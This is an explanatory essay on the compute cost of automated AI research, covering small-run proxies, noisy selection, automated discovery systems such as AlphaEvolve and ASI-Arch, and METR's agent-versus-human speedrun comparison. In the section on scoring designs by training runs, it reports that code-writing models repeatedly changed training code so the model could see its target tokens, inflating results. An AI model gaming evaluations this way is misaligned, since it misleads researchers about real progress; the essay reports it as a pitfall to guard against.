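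A laboratory could cut the example further, from 192 GPU-hours to 160, by continuing the survivors' first runs instead of starting again. This is risky when comparing optimizers. Developers usually lower the *learning rate*, the size of each update to the model, toward the end of training, and *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as this happens. A short run in which the learning rate also falls at the end is a fairer test than the opening part of a long run.

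### Do small models pick the right winners?

The best evidence concerns training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared 25 *data recipes*, or ways of collecting and filtering text. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points per size, making 1,050 models in all. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether results from the smaller models predicted which recipe would have the higher average score on ten benchmarks at 1 billion parameters.

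Runs with 150-million-parameter models correctly identified the better of two recipes in about 80% of pairs, and each used about 2% of the compute of a large run. If results follow bell curves, that accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.81 between small and large results. The recipe that wins at the small size would then have, at the large size, about 81% of the best recipe's advantage over the average one. I roughly calculate that if small runs were used to cut 16 recipes to four, the best recipe would survive about 85% of the time, close to the 80% assumed above.

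Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a *scaling law*, a curve that relates a model's performance to its size or compute, and extrapolating it to the large model. None did better for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. The choice of benchmark mattered more. Small models predicted the winner on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with 0.001% of the large model's compute, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even much larger ones did little better than chance. Measuring how much probability a small model gave to the right answer, instead of counting its right answers, also helped. On some benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, this predicted more than 80% of the large-model winners with 0.01% of the compute.

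The large models in this study were still small by commercial standards. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) mentions a case in which small models accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model, using a thousandth of the compute. It also points out that no number of small runs can show that a result will carry over to a larger scale, so researchers have to check with larger runs.

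### When the settings are wrong

A small run can lead to the wrong choice because of its training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a well-known dataset with a version that had more duplicates removed. The original did better at one ordinary learning rate, and the other version did better at a slightly higher one. A company would tune its large model's settings to whichever dataset it chose, so a small test at one fixed learning rate may not show which dataset is better for the large model. Wang, Wu and colleagues instead trained the small models with a learning rate far below normal. Across 23 data recipes, this raised the correlation between a 125-million-parameter model's ranking of the recipes and a tuned 1-billion-parameter model's ranking to more than 0.95.

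Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small tests of changes to the model itself have a bad reputation mainly because of poor tuning. They trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with many random combinations of settings and tried to fit a scaling law to the best results. They found no reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations per size. They could see one with 64, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the results of models about eight times larger.

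Small models need more tuning than larger ones because fewer settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A laboratory would have to try about 37 combinations at the smaller size, and about 9 at the larger, for a 95% chance of finding at least one good one. This tuning uses up part of the compute that small runs save. One run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million, so trying 256 combinations for one proposal at 34 million takes a quarter of the compute of a large run. Doing this for 16 proposals takes as much as four large runs.

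Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on an old question, whether a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) should normalise its signals before or after each layer's main computation. Researchers took almost three years to settle on "before". The small experiments supported the same answer using about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters, though Lourie and colleagues knew the answer in advance. However, one of their two extrapolation methods predicted that "after" would become the better choice at some size beyond those they tested. They recommend trusting comparisons near the sizes trained and being wary of forecasts for much larger models.

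Settings also explain much of the disagreement about the optimizer Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. It also attributes many claims of twofold gains to comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing the learning rate alone could make one commonly used version of AdamW twice as fast.

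Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if they used a particular rule to adjust its settings to the model's size. Without the rule, the advantage soon vanished. Because prediction error falls slowly with compute, a 2% difference in error can mean a 40% difference in estimated compute. A small tuning mistake can therefore hide a real gain or create a false one. According to *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), nobody has a reliable rule for carrying settings over to very large models that use only a few of their parts on each token.

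### Gains that grow with the model

Better tuning cannot help if an improvement really is small in small models and large in big ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most past progress in pretraining came from such improvements. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the changes responsible.

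They first replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so a laboratory that combines the results of separate tests this way can overestimate the total gain.

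Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20 million for the LSTM. The transformer's efficiency advantage was 7.9 times for an easy target and 29 times for a harder one that needed more compute. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data multiplied it by another 3.7, and the remaining changes together by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain when it is counted in doublings of efficiency.

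They conclude that a transformative idea may look modest in a small test, and that some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better. The transformer doesn't fully support this worry, because it was already far ahead of the LSTM in their small runs. The rule for dividing compute is a better example, because the old and new rules gave similar results at the model sizes researchers had used to derive the old one, and differed only in larger models.

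MuonH, a recent variant of Muon that holds the overall size of parameter matrices fixed, is an even clearer case of an improvement that small runs can miss. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found it about as efficient as ordinary Muon in a model with 8 layers and 1.58 times as efficient in one with 24. A selection process that first eliminated ideas using 8-layer models could easily have dropped it. When learning rates were transferred incorrectly, MuonH fell to 0.70 times Muon's efficiency at the largest size, so a careless large test could have rejected it too.

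Gundlach and colleagues' figures depend on a very long extrapolation. Training a model of 29 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and they project to 1.3 × 10²², over 100,000 times more. Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws fitted separately to models of about the same size agreed near the data but differed widely far beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with compute, and that better tuning might narrow the gap. When they raised or lowered the measured difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

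The innovations that Gundlach's team chose also favour its conclusion. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach concedes that the team picked historically important changes, which are the ones that kept working as models grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models but suggests this may be because developers were building ever larger models. If so, researchers confined to small models might find more methods that work at small scale.

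Data may matter more than any of these changes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares changes in models since GPT-2 with changes in training data and suggests, as a naive reading, that better data explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. If that reading is right, small tests would be more useful than their results suggest, because small models ranked data recipes fairly well.

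### What Muon shows about small contests

The benefit of Muon, which developers now use for large models, was already visible in speedrun tests of a few GPU-hours. Other speedrun improvements seem similar. Gundlach found that the contest's accumulated gains were only slightly smaller at 1.5 billion parameters than at 124 million. None of the changes clearly depended on scale in the way the transformer did.

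Muon alone can't show how often ideas that work in small runs also work in large ones, though, because people remember it for having succeeded. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the contest's other tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. Gundlach describes such tricks as hacks that help only at one model size.

A small-scale test can pass a trick that works only in small models, or reject an idea that would have helped large ones. The second error is worse, because the laboratory may never look at the idea again, whereas one larger run will usually expose the first. A partial remedy is to test each proposal at two sizes and promote some whose results improve with size, even if they are behind. When data grows in step with the model, a model a quarter as large takes a sixteenth of the compute, so adding it increases the compute for a test by about 6%, before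 tuning. However, two nearby sizes give only a rough idea of the trend, and random variation between runs can easily hide it.

### The best of many noisy results

Keeping the best of several identical runs inflates a method's score, as it did for the agents in InnovationEval. A laboratory that chooses the highest-scoring of many different proposals has a similar problem, because it is choosing partly for luck.

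Suppose a lab tests 16 proposals whose true gains average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each run adds a random error with the same standard deviation. Measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to gain 2.5 points on average. Half of the variance in measured gains comes from random error, so the winner's true gain averages only 1.25 points, which is what a fresh run would show on average.

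| Plan | Runs | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| One run each, then three more for the top four | 28 | About 1.9 | About 1.5 |
| Four runs each | 64 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The best proposal's true gain averages 1.77 points, so no plan can average more than that. Repeating only the leaders gives most of the benefit of repeating everything, with a quarter of the extra runs. Repeats matter more as the number of proposals grows, because the best of 16 useless proposals will look 1.77 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of 1,000 will look 3.24 better. Successive halving gives some protection against this inflation. In the worked example, only one proposal reaches the last stage, so its full run, if started afresh, gives an estimate that selection has not inflated.

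Repeating runs takes more computing time when the differences between recipes are small, because more repeats are needed to detect them. Magnusson and colleagues found that benchmark scores for some data recipes had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between runs at 1 billion parameters. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a laboratory would need 32 runs of each of two recipes to make a 1-point difference twice as large as its standard error. At roughly 420 GPU-hours per run, those 64 runs would take about 27,000 GPU-hours.

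Prediction error is much less noisy than benchmark scores. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) tested AIMuon, a variant of Muon, on GPT-2-small (about 124 million parameters) with three random starting points. AIMuon lowered the prediction error from Muon's 3.1980 to 3.1945, while repeat runs varied by only about 0.0005, so the improvement is probably not luck. On two larger models, each method got a single run, and AIMuon beat the runner-up by 0.0008 and 0.0005. If larger models vary as much as the small one, these leads could easily be luck, although giving every method the same starting point and data order may have cancelled some of the noise.

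Small runs take the least compute to repeat. Prime Intellect's agents ran roughly 10,000 speedrun experiments in about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 each, and reduced the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. Running the best 100 results ten more times each would have added a tenth to the compute used. At 4,000 GPU-hours per run, the same 1,000 repeats would take 4 million GPU-hours.

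## How do automated discovery systems decide what to test?

Automated discovery systems, such as Prime Intellect's agents, can run thousands of experiments without a person choosing each one. Most of them repeat a loop in which a language model edits a program, an automatic test scores the new version, and the best programs so far go into the prompt for the next edit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the test measuring fitness.

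A person has to provide the starting program and the test. The program can be the thing that needs improving, such as slow code, or it can search for an answer, such as a way of packing circles into a square. Each system then needs rules for deciding which earlier program to edit, whether to test the new version, and how much compute to use on the test.

### From millions of attempts to a few hundred

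Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used small language models to rewrite a single function of up to 20 lines. It needed millions of attempts, so each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses stronger models to edit files of several hundred lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that it needs only thousands of attempts, so each test can use about 100 compute-hours. The total is still large, since 2,000 such tests would take 200,000 compute-hours.

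AlphaEvolve saves compute with an *evaluation cascade*. Each new program first runs on small, easy cases and moves on to harder ones only if its results are promising. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends first checking whether the code compiles and is safe to run, which takes even less compute. Programs that fail get a score such as −10,000.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also sped up a kernel, a low-level program that runs on a chip, by 23% on average, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. That 1% saves much more computing time than the tests use, because each test only has to time a kernel.

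Novikov and colleagues measured the value of building on earlier programs by running a version of their system that always gave the language model the original program. This version did clearly worse for the same compute on both tasks they tried. They did not run a version without the cascade, so their results don't show how much compute it saves.

ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, cuts the number of tests further. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin report in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) that it needed only 150 tests to beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles. Before testing a program, ShinkaEvolve measures how similar its code is to that of each program already tested. If any similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is really different, and ShinkaEvolve rejects it if it isn't.

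It chooses which program to edit next at random, giving program i a weight of

wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − median score)) × 1/(1 + Nᵢ)

where Fᵢ is the program's score, Nᵢ is the number of new versions already made from it, λ sets how much the score matters, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a good program has a first factor of 0.9 and eight new versions, while an average one has 0.5 and none. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.5, so ShinkaEvolve is five times as likely to edit the average program.

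Lange and colleagues tested these rules on circle packing. Always editing the best program worked well at first but soon stopped producing improvements, while the weighted choice kept producing them. Always starting from the original program did worst. Rejecting near-duplicates by similarity alone helped substantially, and adding the language model's judgement helped only slightly more.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is much simpler. An agent changes the code for training a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the prediction error falls. The technology site VentureBeat reports that the agent ran 126 experiments in one night. Karpathy reported that in a longer run it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. At five minutes each, the 700 tests took about 58 GPU-hours, or about 3 GPU-hours per change kept.

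Some of those changes may have been kept by luck, because autoresearch always edits the best version so far and keeps any change that scores better. If all 700 changes had been useless and their scores had varied at random, about six would still have set a new record. Autoresearch kept twenty, and Karpathy found that together they made training about 11% faster, so most of the gain was probably real.

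### Training the model on one problem

Unlike all these systems, which leave the language model unchanged, TTT-Discover trains its model by reinforcement learning while it works on a single problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b and gave it 25,600 attempts per problem, in 50 rounds of 512. A run cost about $500, or 2 cents per attempt, including both generation and training.

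Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a search needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and a larger β puts more weight on the best ones. Suppose one model always scores 1, while another scores 5 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. With β = 2, the formula gives the first model 2 and the second 7.7, so training would favour the one that is occasionally excellent.

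TTT-Discover follows the same principle when it chooses which earlier answer to build on. It rates each one by the best result it has led to, not the average, and adds a bonus for promising answers it has rarely tried.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared it with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

| Problem | Best human result | Independent attempts | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
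|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | Not reported | 1,161 |

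TTT-Discover helped most on the kernel. Independent attempts produced code almost four times slower than the best human version, while TTT-Discover beat that version by 15%. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts alone beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. OpenEvolve's long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer, so OpenEvolve's results may understate what this kind of search can do.

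### Do the clever rules matter?

Simple methods often do as well as elaborate ones. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method $20 for model calls. One simple method, which generated many independent programs and kept the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which showed the language model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, did so on six. Showing the model earlier programs may therefore help even without selecting the best ones. However, ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so several of these results could be due to chance.

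How a person sets up the problem can matter far more than which search method they use. On one inequality, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all the methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports a similar result for neural network design. On one image task, random search reached an error rate of 11.28% after 160 tests in a well-chosen set of possible designs, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 tests in another set.

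A language model is not always the best source of edits. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) looked for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which changes and combines candidates by fixed rules, found codes that could hold 47% more information in total than the language model's, using 14,000 tests compared with 213,000. Unlike the language model's search, however, that algorithm got no feedback on how well its codes protected against errors. A second genetic algorithm found working codes in two cases where the language model had failed, but they scored at most 4.0 on an overall measure, compared with 12.0 for the language model's best code.

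### Searching among research ideas

In Si's earlier study, paid participants carried out AI-written ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the participants with software in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A language model proposes ideas in ordinary language, a language model turns them into code, and a scheduler runs the experiments on GPUs. The main tests used the same model for both proposing and coding.

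The system worked on two tasks. One was to improve GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The other was a pretraining task based on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which each idea got 25 minutes on eight GPUs. In each round, the system tested 50 or 80 ideas. Some combined earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, while others had to differ from what the system had already tried. Over ten rounds, it gradually shifted from trying new directions to combining earlier ideas.

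On the mathematics task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found this solution by simplifying GRPO and then tuning its settings. But a typical idea left accuracy about the same or lowered it, with averages ranging from 44.4% to 48.4% depending on the model and the kind of idea.

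Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon stopped finding better ideas, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding them over the ten rounds. Newer models might continue for longer. On the mathematics task, 84% of Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. An idea's failure in such a system may therefore be due more to the code than to the idea.

On the pretraining task, Si and colleagues compared three rounds of search with 240 independent ideas from the same model, GPT-5. The search clearly outperformed the independent ideas once it could use earlier results, which seems to conflict with Gideoni and colleagues' finding that simple methods are enough.

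Gideoni and colleagues gave each method the same budget for model calls, while Si and colleagues gave each the same number of experiments. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent attempts can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. Tokens are a sensible measure when tests are nearly free, but each pretraining test used 3.3 GPU-hours, or about $7, hundreds of times the cost per attempt in TTT-Discover. For tests this expensive, a laboratory should compare search methods by results per experiment. The choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because the simple methods also did well per test in Gideoni and colleagues' study.

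### Training on the results

Si and colleagues also used the experiment results to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. They based the reward for each idea on its score and gave zero to ideas whose code failed. On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% after 40 rounds of training, but the best idea in each round did not improve. The average was still below the 48.0% baseline because failed ideas counted as zero.

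The model had learned to propose ideas that were likely to run. Ideas that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail to run, so training shortened the reasoning. Among the ideas for pretraining, two simple changes accounted for 51 of 128 in the first round and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds. By then, running all 128 experiments in a round mostly wasted compute, because nearly all of them tested the same two changes.

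If every run used its full time, those 68 rounds took about 29,000 GPU-hours. The ten-round search used up to 2,700 GPU-hours per model and found much better ideas, although its language models were stronger than Qwen3-30B. TTT-Discover's training objective rewards exceptional results, which might reduce the problem, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test it on language-model training.

### What ASI-Arch counted as a success

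ASI-Arch applied the loop to the design of language models. It searched for better forms of linear attention, an alternative to the method transformers use to relate the words in a text that needs less computation. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,773 experiments, about 20,000 GPU-hours and 105 "state-of-the-art" designs (106 in an earlier version of the paper). That is about 190 GPU-hours per such design, or roughly $400 at $2 per GPU-hour.

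Before training a design, ASI-Arch compares the design's stated motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. It also checks the code for errors. During training, it stops any model that learns suspiciously well or trains at less than half the baseline's speed.

Testing designs on small models first probably saved the most computing power. Xu and colleagues tested all 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters, which took about 5.6 GPU-hours per design. They then retrained about 150 designs at 340 million parameters and five at 1.3 billion. These later stages used another 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 67 for each design that reached them. At that rate, putting every design through the later stages would have taken almost 120,000 GPU-hours.

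The cost per success depends heavily on what counts as one.

| Definition of success | Designs | GPU-hours per success |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first stage, against the baseline DeltaNet at 20 million parameters | 1,350 | 7, counting only the first stage |
| Counted as state of the art at 340 million | 105 | 190 |
| Beat DeltaNet's average score at 1.3 billion | 5 | 4,000 |
| Beat Mamba2, the best human design tested, at 1.3 billion | 4 | 5,000 |

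The first stage was easy to pass, and 76% of designs did. The 340-million-parameter models were trained on 1 billion tokens, about three per parameter, far fewer than a developer would use. The gains at 1.3 billion parameters were small. The best design averaged 52.01 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.38 for Mamba2 and 51.04 for DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 50.46, lower than DeltaNet, so a half-point difference may not reliably indicate a better design.

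Xu and colleagues compared designs after training them on the same number of tokens, not for the same amount of time. Their five finalists processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet and used at least 40% more memory. In equal time on the same chips, DeltaNet could train on 21% to 48% more text, which might erase the finalists' advantage. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same 1,773 designs, says the winners may not match the speed of the best human designs even after full optimisation.

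A third of each design's score during the search also came from a language model's rating of qualities such as elegance and novelty, so a design could rise in the ranking without training any better.

ASI-Arch found some improvements that carried over to larger models. All five finalists beat DeltaNet at 1.3 billion parameters, and their average gain on six benchmarks that the search had not used was 0.29 points. Design rules drawn from the 105 successes also improved three other model families, by between 0.14 and 2.05 points. But a laboratory deciding whether to run such a search should expect to need closer to 5,000 GPU-hours per useful design than 190.

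### When each test is a training run

Kernels and mathematical constructions suit these systems because a computer can check them quickly and reliably. It can run a kernel on many inputs, compare the outputs with those of the original code, and measure the kernel's speed. For a mathematical construction, it can calculate the bound that the construction proves. These checks directly measure the result people want, whereas a short training run only suggests how a method will work in a large model.

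Having to train a model for each test also limits how many attempts a system can make. ShinkaEvolve ran for 150 rounds on circle packing but only 30 when each test meant training a language model with 556 million parameters. The shorter search found a better way to spread work among the model's parts, and Lange and colleagues confirmed the gain in a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Si and colleagues did not check whether their winning ideas work at larger scale.

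Slow tests also delay learning because each round depends on the results of the last. AlphaEvolve's search for faster matrix multiplication made 15 successive changes to one program. Testing 15 changes in sequence would take two and a half hours at ten minutes per test, but more than three months at a week per test. More chips allow more tests at once, but they don't remove the wait between rounds.

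Finally, when a system tests designs by training models, there are more ways for a design to score well without being better. In Si and colleagues' early trials, the models writing the code repeatedly changed it so that the language model being trained could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. ASI-Arch discards any design whose training error falls more than 10% below the baseline's, because a gain that large probably comes from such a leak. This rule would also reject a real breakthrough of that size. Simple scores can be wrong too. In the search for quantum codes, a faulty estimate overstated how well some codes prevented errors.

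### Missing failures

Published successes make automated search look cheaper than it is. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p, but a paper that describes only the successful run shows a cost of c. When Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, it reached its published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three with minimal hints. At $20 a run, the lower success rate suggests a cost of about $60 per success instead of $20, though three runs are too few for a precise estimate.

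Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they attempted, so readers can estimate what TTT-Discover cost per record. TTT-Discover set records on three of seven problems in mathematics and kernels. If each problem took one $500 run, a record cost about $1,200. Had the paper left out the other four problems, the cost would have appeared to be $500. Comparing TTT-Discover with AlphaEvolve is harder. Novikov and colleagues gave success rates for mathematics, but Google DeepMind (2026) later published a collection of AlphaEvolve's "most significant impact", from which readers can't tell how many other projects failed.

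Even complete compute figures don't include human labor. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months, refining their problems and scoring rules until it found valid solutions. A fair comparison with human research would have to include the experts' salaries and the compute used by every version of the problem they abandoned.

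## For the same money, do AI agents or human researchers achieve more?

To compare AI agents fairly with human researchers, we need a problem both have worked on, a common score, and a record of what each attempt cost. The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest where Muon first appeared, nearly meets these requirements. On its main track, entrants race to train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its *validation loss*, the prediction error on text kept out of training, falls to 3.28. Entrants may change almost any part of the training code, and everyone builds on the previous record's code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

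Runs are now so short that testing an idea costs little. Since early 2025, progress has also come in many small steps, none larger than 8%, which makes it possible to estimate the cost of a typical step. However, the contest is still a tiny version of commercial training, and its records include only the ideas that worked.

### Where the speed-ups came from

In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the contest's first 77 records by how hard the idea was to think of and where it came from. Entrants had imported some techniques directly from papers or software libraries, adapted others, and invented the rest. Imported techniques made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these give roughly the total speed-up of 31 times. Measured in doublings of speed, imported techniques account for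 more than half of the progress. One of them, a switch to the newly released software library FlexAttention, gave a 30% speed-up by itself.

Inventions became more common as the easy imports ran out. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. One of these systems, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but they didn't look very different from a random sample of recent human records. We can learn little from these four records about the cost of AI progress, because the teams did not disclose how much computing power they used, how many attempts failed or how closely a person guided the work.

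### The human price of a 1% speed-up

In July 2026, METR set out to compare human researchers and AI agents in dollars. For the human side, it interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors about six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster. They recalled spending 142 hours on this work, mostly on ideas that failed. That is a little over 14 hours for each 1% gain in speed.

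METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 use each record's code and discussion to estimate the work behind it. Those estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but on the six records from the interviews they were too low by a factor of 1.58. Scaling them up gives about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

The correction is uncertain because it is based on only six records. The factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.62, which would make the price between about $1,600 and $3,900. The price also leaves out work that nobody can assign to one record. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas over a year in which he set 18 records. Including those hours would add about 28 per record and roughly double the price.

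The $2,500 figure applies only from about record 19 onward. Before that, a 1% improvement cost around $200, because entrants were mostly adopting techniques that others had already invented. Since then, the cost has stayed surprisingly steady while training time fell by 57%. METR doubts that it would stay steady over a wider range, since good ideas normally get harder to find.

### The expenditure horizon

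METR then compared this price with what agents achieve. Let H(x) be the percentage speed-up that people can be expected to find for x dollars, and A(x) the speed-up that an agent finds for the same money, including its model calls and its experiments. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget x* at which the two are equal:

A(x*) = H(x*)

If the human price is constant, H(x) is the straight line x/2,500. An agent's curve usually rises quickly and then flattens, so it starts above the human line and later crosses it. The agent achieves more for the money below the horizon, and a person achieves more above it. An agent that found nothing would have a horizon of zero. If an agent's returns no longer diminished faster than a person's, the curves would never cross and there would be no horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout AI development, AI research would be automated by many definitions.

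METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 and up to five days. The agents started from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds, and each could use 32 H100s at once. METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times, because keeping the best of many noisy scores exaggerates progress.

The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise and vanished in the reruns. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer then reviewed the changes made by the two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and judged about 70% of them good enough to merge into the public code. Those changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and about 50% of GPT-5.5's.

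| Model | Speed-up after reruns | Expenditure horizon | Speed-up fit to merge | Human price of the mergeable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 | About 0.9% | $2,250 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 | About 0.5% | $1,250 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 | None | None |

At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have brought about 4%, so people were clearly the better buy for the whole budget.

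The agents' best changes were useful engineering. GPT-5.5 studied how long each step of training took and rebuilt the code that feeds data to the chips, a change the maintainer called the "coolest one". Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps. The maintainer rejected other changes as brittle, such as one that stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, mostly small variations in the same few settings. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would help less with training other models than typical human changes do.

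### What the horizon depends on

METR also calculated the horizons with a cheaper and a dearer human price.

| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models swap places in the first row, and Opus 4.8's horizon falls by a factor of 27 when the human price falls by a factor of 2.5. At $1,000 per 1%, the human line rises so steeply that it overtakes the agent's almost immediately. The horizon is therefore more useful for comparing agents than for deciding exactly when to hire someone, and even that comparison is uncertain when the agents are close.

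Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since the agents had 32 chips available all the time and little reason to use them sparingly. But it argues that a cheaper setup would barely change the horizons, because the agents' curves had already flattened. Even if Opus 4.8 had achieved its 1.5% at no cost, its horizon would have risen only to $3,750, which is what it costs human researchers to achieve 1.5%.

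But a laboratory short of compute faces higher experiment costs, which would have a much larger effect. Suppose experiments are 75% of an agent's costs and the laboratory's shadow price of compute is three times the rental price. The agent's true costs are then 2.5 times what METR counted (0.25 + 0.75 × 3). Multiplying the agent's costs by 2.5 has the same effect on the crossing as dividing the human price by 2.5, which is METR's $1,000 case. Opus 4.8 would fall behind a person once it had used $120 of resources at rental prices, or $300 at the laboratory's own prices, so its horizon would be $300 instead of $3,300.

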